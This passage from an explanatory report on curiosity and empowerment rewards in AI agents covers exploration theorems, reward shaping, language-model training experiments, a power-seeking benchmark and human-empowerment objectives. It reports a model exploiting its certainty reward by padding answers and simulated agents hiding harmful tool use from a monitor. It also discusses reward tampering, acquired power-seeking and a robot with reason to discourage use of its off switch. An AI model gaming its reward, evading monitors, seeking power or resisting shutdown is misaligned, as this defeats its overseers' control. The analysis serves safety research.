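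An agent might instead change its utility function to one that the box could satisfy. Hibbard proves that it won't if it modifies itself only for a strict improvement, its discount factor is constant, and the environment can't read or write its program. The last assumption excludes the situation in the second part of Ring and Orseau's analysis. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) gives a more exact condition: the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of the changes and judges them by its *current* utility function.

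Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed another remedy, in which the agent treats the reward signal as evidence about what its utility function should be, rather than maximising the signal itself. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper with the signal, and nobody has to list the actions that count as tampering.

Under Hibbard's method, an empowerment maximiser would measure its control over the modelled world rather than over its sensors. Displaying a million images would then earn no reward. But the agent could gain empowerment only through real objects and people, so preventing self-deception would restore its incentive to control them.

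### Exploring until something fatal happens

An agent that sees the world accurately can still come to harm, because it may have to try a dangerous action to learn its effects. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent, but Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption.

They studied agents that are *asymptotically optimal*. In the strong version, the agent's policy π must satisfy

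$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^\pi(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

with probability 1 in every environment that a computer could simulate. $V^\pi$ is the average reward the agent can expect after its history so far, weighted by its discounting, and $V^*$ is the best that any policy could achieve from the same point. Both lie between 0 and 1. The requirement is lenient about past mistakes, since an agent in an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could in the trap. But it has to hold in every computable environment, including very peculiar ones.

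The theorem also assumes that the agent can't come arbitrarily close to receiving the maximum reward forever (the *No Heaven Assumption*). Given this, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a computable plan has at least a fixed probability ε of causing the event within a fixed number of steps.

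The proof works by imagining a world in which one more attempt would have paid off:

1. Take any action and any recognisable situation that recurs forever. Suppose that the agent tries the action in that situation only five times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent must approach optimal value there too.
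3. Because the agent never makes the sixth attempt, it would see and do the same things in both worlds. In the second, it would pass up a value of 1 each time the situation recurred, while the No Heaven Assumption keeps the value it actually gets below 1 by some margin. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent can't have stopped after five attempts, or after any other number.
4. The same reasoning extends to longer plans, one step at a time. The agent therefore carries out every computable plan, from every recurring situation, infinitely often.
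5. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance that it still hasn't happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For a one-in-a-million event, ten million attempts reduce this to about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump repeatedly until it no longer could.

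If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either something destroys the agent or the agent permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. An advanced agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities, since even a pen can be dangerous.

The theorem also applies if the event is the agent poisoning a city's water, because the proof doesn't depend on who gets hurt. But the poisoning won't necessarily happen. People might guard the water so well that no plan retains a fixed chance of success, the agent might destroy itself first, or the city might disappear for some other reason. The theorem doesn't give probabilities for these outcomes, and it applies equally to welcome events, such as the agent curing a disease. It does show that this kind of exploration has no built-in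 safeguard, so any protection has to come from the agent losing the opportunity to do harm.

The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent could behave well for a thousand years without contradicting it. It covers only agents that never entirely stop exploring, which excludes AIXI. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why an agent might stop exploring with a choice between two buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never starts giving reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will never give reward rises to at least 102 in 103, and another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward. A sensible agent gives up at that point,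 although the button might still start giving 1 later.

The proof also does not carry over directly to an agent that seeks only information, even though Aslanides reports a theorem that the ideal information seeker is asymptotically optimal by its own measure. The proof's second step needs a world that gives the maximum reward forever, and no world can keep supplying information at a constant rate to an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite. The proof applies most clearly to agents that pursue a task and use curiosity to explore. Two of the three designs that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts of information-seeking. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of hiding a permanent penalty, all three designs explored until they triggered one. Cohen and colleagues would rather have a trusted mentor choose the exploratory actions.

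### Curiosity and control on a grid with lava

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compares curiosity with control-seeking in a grid world containing walls, lava that kills the agent, and ice on which it slips at random. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. From there, it can reach a larger area by a short route over ice or a longer, more reliable one.

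The first set of agents knew their own position and direction, and had to learn what their moves did. Each ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps, with no task. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how it would slip, and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never died, because it never left its starting state. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and avoided places it couldn't control once it had recognised them, which gave it more discoveries per death.

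The information seeker kept going back to the ice because its practical estimate of information gain didn't fully screen out noise. The empowerment agent was cautious because it looked only one step ahead and its model began by treating every outcome of an untried move as equally likely, so unfamiliar ground appeared to offer no control. An agent that already had a good model and looked further ahead would have had less reason to stay on familiar ground.

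Mantiuk and colleagues then ran Dreamer, a system that learns its own representation of the world from images, for a million steps. With empowerment as its reward, it explored the whole first room but still didn't get through the gap. Combining the two rewards helped less than before.

They also trained Dreamer without a task in four kinds of world, either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random, then gave it a task in a new layout. Training with novelty or information gain prepared it better for predictable worlds, while training with empowerment prepared it better for random ones. In predictable worlds, the empowerment agent had settled in a spot away from walls and lava, but in random ones it had to keep moving to stay in control. The information-gain agent instead got stuck in random worlds, where it became fixated on walls that moved at random. Combined rewards generally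 worked at least as well as either reward alone.

Death in these experiments only ended an episode, and the agent started the next one with everything it had learned. The information seeker could therefore discover that lava was fatal by dying in it, which an agent with one life can't do. The lava also harmed nobody else, so the experiments didn't test whether either agent would endanger people.

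## Intrinsic rewards combined with task rewards

The agents on the lava grid explored without a task, but most practical systems have one. Their designers combine the two rewards in a weighted sum, $r = r_{\text{task}} + \eta\, r_{\text{intrinsic}}$, where the weight η converts bits into units of task reward. At η = 0.1, the agent will give up one unit of task reward for anything over 10 bits. If η is too high, the agent behaves much as it would with no task. How high is too high depends on how good the agent is at earning bits.

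### Why no fixed weight suits every agent

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 per step, and at each step the agent must choose between working and looking for a bonus. If it can find 1 bit per step, any bonus weight η above 1 will lead it to choose the bonus. If a more capable agent can generate a million bits per step, η must be below one in a million to keep it working. Yudkowsky's encrypting device supplies a billion bits a second, so with one-second steps the limit would be one in a billion.

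A weight of one in a billion is too small to encourage a weaker agent to explore, because giving up a single step of work would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than a billion bits. Tests on the weaker agent wouldn't reveal the danger of a larger weight. At η = 0.5, the weaker agent stays at work because leaving would earn it only 0.5 per step, but the stronger agent could earn 500,000 per step by leaving.

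Caron and colleagues note that maximising the weighted sum is closely related to maximising task reward while collecting a set amount of intrinsic reward. The two lead to different behaviour as the agent becomes more capable. An agent that can collect a million bits of intrinsic reward per step would meet a quota of 1,000 bits in one step, then return to the task. With a fixed weight above one in a million, the same agent would keep collecting intrinsic reward and never return to the task.

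### Caps and decay

Designers can also cap the bonus. If the cap is 0.5 per step and the task gives a reward of 1 per step, the agent keeps working however capable it becomes. But many tasks give a reward only at the end. If a task takes 1,000 steps and gives a reward of 100 on completion, the agent does better to ignore it and collect up to 500 in bonuses over the same period. The cap would have to be below 0.1 to make the task the better choice. If finishing the task also ended the bonuses, an agent that didn't discount future rewards would have a reason never to finish, however low the cap.

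If the weight η decays, it has to fall at least as fast as the agent's ability to earn bits rises. If that ability doubles every month, η must at least halve every month, and a schedule fixed in advance can't adjust to a sudden discovery. Once η reaches zero, the intrinsic reward no longer conflicts with the task, but any harm the agent has already caused remains.

Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses for information gain converge to zero without a schedule once the agent is certain enough about how its world works. This also limits how much task reward the agent will sacrifice. If its initial uncertainty amounts to a million bits, it can expect to gain at most a million bits in its lifetime. If each bit is worth η = 0.01 units of task reward, it will give up at most 10,000 units to learn. Bonuses for prediction error have no such limit in a noisy world. Even with information gain, the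 limit applies only to the task reward the designers lose. It does not cover harm to other people, and an agent could black out a city in far fewer than 10,000 steps.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a mixture in which the intrinsic part also disappears. The agent scores a goal as

$$V - (1-\alpha)\hat V,$$

where $V$ is the value it can obtain by pursuing the goal, $\hat V$ is the value it currently expects, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a goal worth 10 from which the agent expects 4 scores 6.8. Once the agent has learned the goal's true value, the score drops to 2. A new goal worth 5, from which it expects nothing, then scores higher. If people fix the goal, this formula leaves an experienced agent pursuing the task in the ordinary way. But Gershman would also let agents choose their own goals by the same formula, to produce open-ended learning, and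 such an agent would keep moving on to things it doesn't yet know how to do.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that can speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives every state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and pays the agent for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

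$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the agent adds up these payments with discounting, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the first remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards, so every policy gets the same total and the task alone decides which is best. In its basic form, the theorem has three conditions:

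- The potential is bounded and depends only on the state.
- The bonus uses the same discount factor as the task.
- The agent either continues forever or ends in a state with a potential of zero.

Empowerment can meet these conditions. On the grid it is 2.58 bits in a corner and 3.70 bits in the open, and it is zero when the agent is off. Suppose a single move takes the agent from the corner to open ground, with γ = 0.9. The move adds 0.9 × 3.70 − 2.58 = 0.75 bits to the reward, and each later step in the open subtracts 0.37 bits. The discounted total is −2.58 bits, the same as if the agent had stayed in the corner.

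An agent that is new to the task soon discovers the 0.75 bits, which push it towards open ground, but the push disappears once it has worked out all the later deductions. The shaping bonus then gives it no reason to disable its off switch or control anybody, although its task still might. As an agent becomes more capable, an intrinsic reward in a weighted sum distracts it more from its task, whereas a shaping bonus affects its behaviour less.

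Most other intrinsic rewards don't have this form. A novelty bonus depends on the agent's history as well as its present state, and the agent keeps the bonus when it returns to where it started. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that many of these rewards come from functions that are still being trained, which earlier shaping theory didn't cover. Their method gives the agent the intrinsic reward throughout an episode, then subtracts the total at the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. In two small grid worlds, this stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and could speed up its training.

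The amount subtracted for each bonus grows with the delay, which becomes a problem in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps leads to a subtraction of about 23,000 on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained with this method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has long episodes, never scored a point. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a more general method that can subtract each bonus sooner. A delay of one step worked best, but the agent still scored less than one with an ordinary RND bonus.

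Forbes and colleagues also tested a weight that fell steadily to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. This kind of decay guarantees the right objective for the second half of training, but the agent still needed the bonus to play well.

Their own method adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions look best for the task, and then just enough to prevent that. A version that phased in these corrections gradually scored highest, significantly above the ordinary bonus. The method depends on the agent's estimates of each action's value, so it offers little protection while those estimates are poor. The proofs for all these methods also concern the policy that training eventually reaches, but an agent can do damage before then.

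### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Developers often train language models to reason by setting them mathematical or programming problems and rewarding answers that a program can verify. The models tend to settle too early on a few familiar approaches, so some researchers add a bonus for exploring. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for responses that it finds surprising itself:

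$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for correctness and $B$ is the average surprise of the response, measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The factor α scales the surprise, κ sets the cap, and the weight $\omega_t$ typically declines during training. Without a cap, the model could earn more by writing improbable nonsense. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1, with κ = 2 and $\omega_t$ = 1. With the surprise bonus, right answers earn between 1 and 1.5 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.5, so a wrong answer earns less than any right one, however surprising it is.

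The cap works because each response is a complete episode with one reward, so bonuses can't build up as they do in a 1,000-step task. The bonus favours unfamiliar approaches that succeed and penalises confident mistakes most heavily. A second version trains several networks to predict the model's reward and gives a bonus where their predictions disagree. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about 3 percentage points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

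They had first tried an ordinary novelty bonus based on how often the model produced each kind of response, but most responses fell into the same few categories. *Count Counts* (2025) makes a count-based bonus work by restricting it. It scales the bonus so that it can't outweigh the reward for correctness, and ignores isolated spikes. In mathematics problems without tools, it also excludes any code the model writes, treating it as noise. Excluding code is a human judgement about what deserves curiosity, much like Looks's proposal to weight compression progress by subject.

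### Rewarding a language model for certainty

Another group of methods rewards a model for being confident in its answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that most exploration methods do the opposite and encourage uncertainty. Rewarding confidence is closer to surprise minimisation, and it doesn't require reference answers.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called *self-certainty*. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary $\mathcal V$. Self-certainty is the average divergence of those probabilities from an even spread $U$:

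$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, p_t\big).$$

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens scores zero if it gives each token a probability of 25 per cent. If it gives one token 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, it scores 2.99 bits, whether or not the most likely token is correct.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote seven answers, and training made those with above-average self-certainty more likely. They compared this with the same training algorithm using a reward for correct answers.

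| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (code reasoning) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

The model did nearly as well in mathematics as one trained the ordinary way, and better on programming, which it had not been trained on. But when a frozen copy of the original model calculated the reward, the model being trained learned to exploit that reward. After about 100 updates, it began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by updating the scoring model along with the one being trained.

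Later experiments suggest that this doesn't protect longer training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four certainty rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length, using 6,753 programming problems. The best of the four resulting models scored 16.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, while a model rewarded for correct programs scored 15.4 per cent after 100. The scores of all four then levelled off or declined, and the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3 per cent by step 200.

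The models rewarded for certainty learned to give short answers, which are easier to be certain about. Their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100, with much more repetition and much less reasoning. The model rewarded for correctness still wrote about 5,300 tokens. Training first on certainty and then on correctness did not significantly improve on training for correctness from the start. Jin and colleagues recommend using rewards that a program can verify where possible, and otherwise using certainty only early in training.

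He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, attribute this rise and fall to sharpening. The rewards strengthen a model's existing preferences without giving it new information. If a model gives one answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and another answer the rest of the time, sharpening moves it towards always giving the first, whether or not that answer is correct. They found the same pattern with every method they tried, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

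The intrinsic reward helped at first but did damage when the models optimised it harder, which fits the general worry about capable maximisers. The damage was mild because these models could affect their certainty only through what they wrote. Gaining computers or influence would not have made their answers any more certain, so the reward did not encourage them to seek either.

### How a means could become an end

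An AI might also acquire an intrinsic objective that its designers never gave it. People usually want money at first for what it buys, but some come to want it even when they have nothing in particular to spend it on. Some AI safety researchers suspect that training could cause the same change in an AI, and call the process *intrinsification*.

Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of tasks, and having more computing power, money or access helps with nearly all of them. Training could produce an agent that works out each time whether more access would help, or one that simply values access. The two would earn almost the same reward in training, so training would do little to favour the first, and the second might be easier to learn. When access no longer helped with the task, the first agent would stop seeking it, but the second would continue, for the same reasons as an empowerment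 maximiser.

This is a hypothesis about what training might produce, and the evidence from human psychology that supports it may not apply to machines. Instrumental behaviour alone doesn't confirm it. For example, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to build shelters although they earned rewards only for staying hidden. To show that building had become a final goal, researchers would have to observe hiders building shelters even when nobody was looking for them and building reduced their reward. Developers could make intrinsification less likely by including many tasks where extra power is useless or counterproductive, so that an agent that sought it anyway would lose reward.

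The same process could make decaying a curiosity bonus ineffective, because an agent might keep its drive to explore after the bonus was gone. The agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* worse as its bonus faded showed no sign of this, but one game is a very limited test.

### Measuring curiosity and power-seeking

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in 13 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since surpassed all 13. The framework scores dangerous capabilities, the ability to evade monitoring, and five "misaligned motives", two of which are curiosity and power-seeking. The researchers measured each of these two motives in two ways.

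| Measure | What the model faces | What raises its score |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity, direct | 200 ambiguous requests | Asking for clarification |
| Curiosity, indirect | 150 multiple-choice questions | Exploring something unknown despite a safety-related cost |
| Power-seeking, "intrinsic" | 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no obvious task | Choosing the option that brings power |
| Power-seeking, instrumental | 400 planning exercises under increasing pressure | Plans to gather resources or extend its own powers |

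Curiosity scores were generally low, while power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied considerably between models. Models scored highest on favouring AI over people and on telling users what they want to hear, with many at around 0.5 or above on a scale from 0 to 1. In three Qwen models that can run with or without extended reasoning, switching it on raised the average of the five motive scores by 18 to 33 per cent. Most of this increase came from favouring AI, so it is weak evidence about how reasoning affects curiosity or power-seeking.

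These scores measure how models answer questions, which is weak evidence of a final goal. A model that asks what an ambiguous request means may only be trying to do the job properly. The "intrinsic" power test comes closest to testing for a final goal, because it removes the task that could make power useful. But a model may choose power in a questionnaire because it has read about people and fictional machines that do, and it gives up nothing by answering that way. It would be stronger evidence if a model repeatedly gave up task reward for control it couldn't use, in varied settings and without a prompt encouraging it.

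Huang and colleagues also put the models through 400 simulated cases in which they could use tools to do something harmful and hide it from a monitor. A model's overall score, the product of its motive, capability and evasion scores, correlated at 0.84 with how often it did so. This supports the overall score as a predictor in simulations like these, but it can't show what motivated the models, because some of the prompts pushed them towards the harmful act. In one case, the printed system prompt tells the agent to save the dangerous part of a malware sample in a hidden folder before deleting the sample, yet the researchers describe the agent's curiosity as overriding its instructions to destroy the malware.

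Curiosity and power-seeking may have mattered little in one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Extra training against its other three motives, which scored higher, reduced its failure rate from 32 to 25 per cent. Training against all five also reduced it to 25 per cent.

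## Rewarding an agent for a person's options

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to control people, because their obedience adds to its options. Designers can instead calculate a person's empowerment and reward the agent for raising it. Such a *human empowerment objective* is attractive because the agent doesn't need to know what the person wants. A robot that clears a blocked corridor helps whether the person is heading for the kitchen or the street.

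### A replacement for Asimov's laws

In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two laws. Conflicts and loopholes abound, which was Asimov's point, as Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) notes. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed three quantities with a similar aim:

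- The person's empowerment gives the robot a reason to protect them, because an injured or trapped person has fewer options.
- The person's influence over the robot, which is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's later state, gives it a reason to respond to them.
- The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to keep itself in working order.

The robot does not need to understand language or human conventions, and the same formulas apply to robots with very different bodies. The formulas also discourage overprotection, because a robot that locked someone indoors might keep them safe but would reduce the person's empowerment.

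The three quantities can conflict. Suppose a person is stuck in a cubicle in the corner of a large room, and a robot can open the cubicle only by permanently jamming itself in the mechanism. The table counts only the positions where the person and the robot can end up after two moves on the usual grid.

| What the robot does | Person's empowerment | Person's influence over the robot | Robot's empowerment | Total |
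|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jams itself and opens the cubicle | 2.58 bits | 0 | 0 | 2.58 bits |
| Waits in another corner, within earshot | 0 | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 5.17 bits |
| Goes to the middle of the room, out of earshot | 0 | 0 | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits |

If all three kinds of empowerment count equally, the robot waits for commands and leaves the person in the cubicle. It would do so even if the person ordered it to open the cubicle, because obeying would leave it unable to carry out any other orders. The robot lets the person out only if their own empowerment counts more than twice as much as each of the other two. A strict ranking like Asimov's would also free the person, but a robot that followed one would destroy itself to increase someone's empowerment by a hundredth of a bit.

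### Helping without guessing the goal

Assistants are usually built to infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then help with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this with raising the person's empowerment. In its grid, a simulated person walks towards a goal while a helper moves blocks that are too heavy for the person. The table gives the results of 100 trials that began with four blocks surrounding the person.

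| How the helper decides | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when they do |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| It infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| It infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
| It infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| It maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

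Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the helper learned nothing new, and the two stayed there until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. The empowerment helper avoided this failure, but people with a good goal-inferring helper reached the goal in about half the time.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls. The copilot earned a reward for landing at the right site, which it couldn't see. One version also earned a bonus for how widely the craft's position could vary after a few random moves, an approximation of empowerment that takes less compute. The bonus made the craft steadier and raised the share of successful landings from 17 to 33 per cent. Because the copilot still had a task reward, this is evidence for adding human empowerment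 to a task reward, not for using it as the only reward. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than on the ground.

The helper in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) could learn by watching, whereas the copilot had to simulate possible futures. Its reward increased with the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one grid, the leader could get to an apple only while the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Helpers with a long enough horizon and a high discount factor opened the door in the first grid and kept out of the way in the second. But some short-sighted helpers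 blocked the entrance to the corridor because the cells inside offered the leader few options.

The longest horizon tested, 12 steps, covered the whole grid, which probably solved the problem by making the corridor look no worse than anywhere else. A longer horizon wouldn't help when a choice really is permanent, because the helper would only see more of the options the leader was giving up.

For larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure of the leader's options, the entropy of its next action. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the leader did about as well with a helper trained on this measure as with one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from pursuers, who caught it less often than when the helpers shared its reward. The researchers suggest that the helpers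 learned better because the entropy measure gave them feedback at every step, while the leader's reward gave feedback only when a pursuer caught it.

The simpler measure worked because a leader with several apples or escape routes within reach might head for any of them. It would work badly for someone who has made up their mind. When a person walks straight to the exit, the entropy of their actions is near zero, so a helper might earn more reward by making them hesitate.

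### A link between options and reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimated effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's actions and future states under the person's actual behaviour. Their system learns two estimates of which future states are likely, one that uses the person's latest action and one that doesn't. The helper's reward is larger when the action changes the estimate more. They tested the helper in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner trained to imitate human players.

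| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The helper trained on effective empowerment scored highest in all three kitchens. It also tended to follow its partner's lead. In one example, it waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full.

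Myers and colleagues also proved a connection between this measure and what people want. For a long enough horizon,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the person's effective empowerment, $J$ is the average reward they obtain across all the goals they might have, β measures how reliably they choose better actions, and $e$ is about 2.718. Raising empowerment therefore raises the minimum that $J$ can be, and quadrupling it doubles that minimum. The proof assumes that it is possible to reach every state and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals are not spread like that. The result also concerns an average, so it promises nothing to a particular person whose one wish is to reach the end of the corridor.

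### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Researchers can use language models to test this kind of reward with real users. A coding assistant often suggests a large block of code with one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to write the obvious part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

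The method trains the assistant on existing programs and needs no ratings from people. At a random point in a program, a language model estimates the probability of each token that follows. The training example is the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, which was about 0.8 in the main experiments. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the combined probability is 0.91 for the first three and 0.55 for all four. The assistant therefore learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

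The justification for letting an assistant write predictable text is that the effective empowerment of writing a token can't exceed the token's entropy, so the person gives up little control. But writing unpredictable text doesn't always give a person much control. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but have no effect on what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first used language models to play the programmer, on 554 competition problems. As the programmer, Gemma-3-27B solved 17.6 per cent of the problems with a trained Llama-3.1-8B assistant and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative they tried. The gains were smaller in some other pairings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

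In a study, 14 of 18 people said they preferred the trained assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. This study used a much lower threshold, about 6 per cent, because people in a pilot had preferred it.

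The assistants learned by imitating selected passages of code and were not rewarded for finding new ways to increase a person's control. These results therefore show that empowerment can be useful for deciding when an assistant should stop, but they are little evidence of what a capable agent would do to maximise empowerment.

### Cannell's argument

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues for using this objective in far more capable systems. He reasons that reproduction comes decades after birth, much too late for a brain to plan every action around it, so evolution gave people drives towards things that help with almost any later goal. On this account, the desires for knowledge, status, wealth and even fun largely derive from empowerment, and the main exceptions are sexual attraction and the related feelings of love and altruism.

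The argument about AI relies on instrumental convergence. If nearly all long-term goals require the same means, an AI can provide those means without a detailed model of the goals. Cannell writes that it "simply needs to empower us." This approach should also cope better with change than modelling people's values, because those values may drift over centuries and any error in the model would grow. Cannell claims that, for a wide class of values, the plan that maximises a person's power approaches the plan that maximises what they value as the discount factor approaches 1.

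That is stronger than the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which allows for exceptions. For example, if someone must settle permanently either on open ground or in a corner, and cares only about something in the corner, the corner is best for them at every discount factor.

Cannell thinks a selfish AI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design, differing only in whose empowerment they calculate. This makes the altruistic version easier to build but also hard to tell from the selfish one, because both would begin by improving themselves and gathering resources. Cannell suggests testing them in simulated worlds, where their behaviour might diverge sooner, and using tools to examine how they reason.

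### Options that people want to use up

The most common reply on the forum where Cannell posted the argument was that people want options in order to use them. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI devoted to his power would oppose his using any of it. For example, such an AI would oppose a person lighting their only match, even if they were sitting in the dark.

Cannell accepts that empowerment always favours saving over spending, and gives this as the reason for the "almost" in the title. To correct this, Cannell proposes using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. Cannell adds that much apparent spending only exchanges one kind of power for another. For example, someone who spends money on an evening with friends strengthens the friendship.

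This is a reasonable design, but it gives up much of the original simplicity. The AI again needs a model of what people value, and someone has to decide where the short term ends. Another commenter pointed out that if the cutoff were too long, the AI would always tell people to save. Every pleasure is also short-term when it happens, so the learned values would have to cover most of what makes a life good.

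Some people want to close off options for good. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family who have a child and can then take fewer kinds of holiday. An assistant that measured their options by counting holiday destinations would discourage them from having the child, which it should not do. Commenters added the example of a protester who volunteers to be tied to a tree, and cited the copilot that hovered in the landing game as experimental evidence. Cannell replied that the game was too short, and that with limited fuel and years of missions ahead, landing safely would keep more options open than hovering until the craft crashed. This reply addresses the spacecraft example but not people who want a commitment because it is permanent.

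A commenter, JenniferRM, raised the hardest case by asking what such an AI would do about somebody who had lived a full life for 500 years and decided to die. Cannell agreed that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would oppose the decision. He argued that any well-designed AI would prevent suicide, since most suicidal people would rather end their suffering than their lives. Another commenter answered that several countries permit euthanasia.

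A similar conflict arises over turning the AI off. A person on the grid with an obedient robot has 7.40 bits of empowerment. An off switch would add 13 outcomes and raise this to 7.51 bits, but pressing it would leave the person with 3.70 bits. A robot rewarded for the person's empowerment therefore has a reason to provide the switch and then persuade the person never to use it. Cannell argues that an AI with the right objective doesn't need to accept correction, and that an AI rewarded for people's empowerment would seek to give them power over itself. But if the objective is wrong, people need a switch that the AI will let them press.

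### Changing the person

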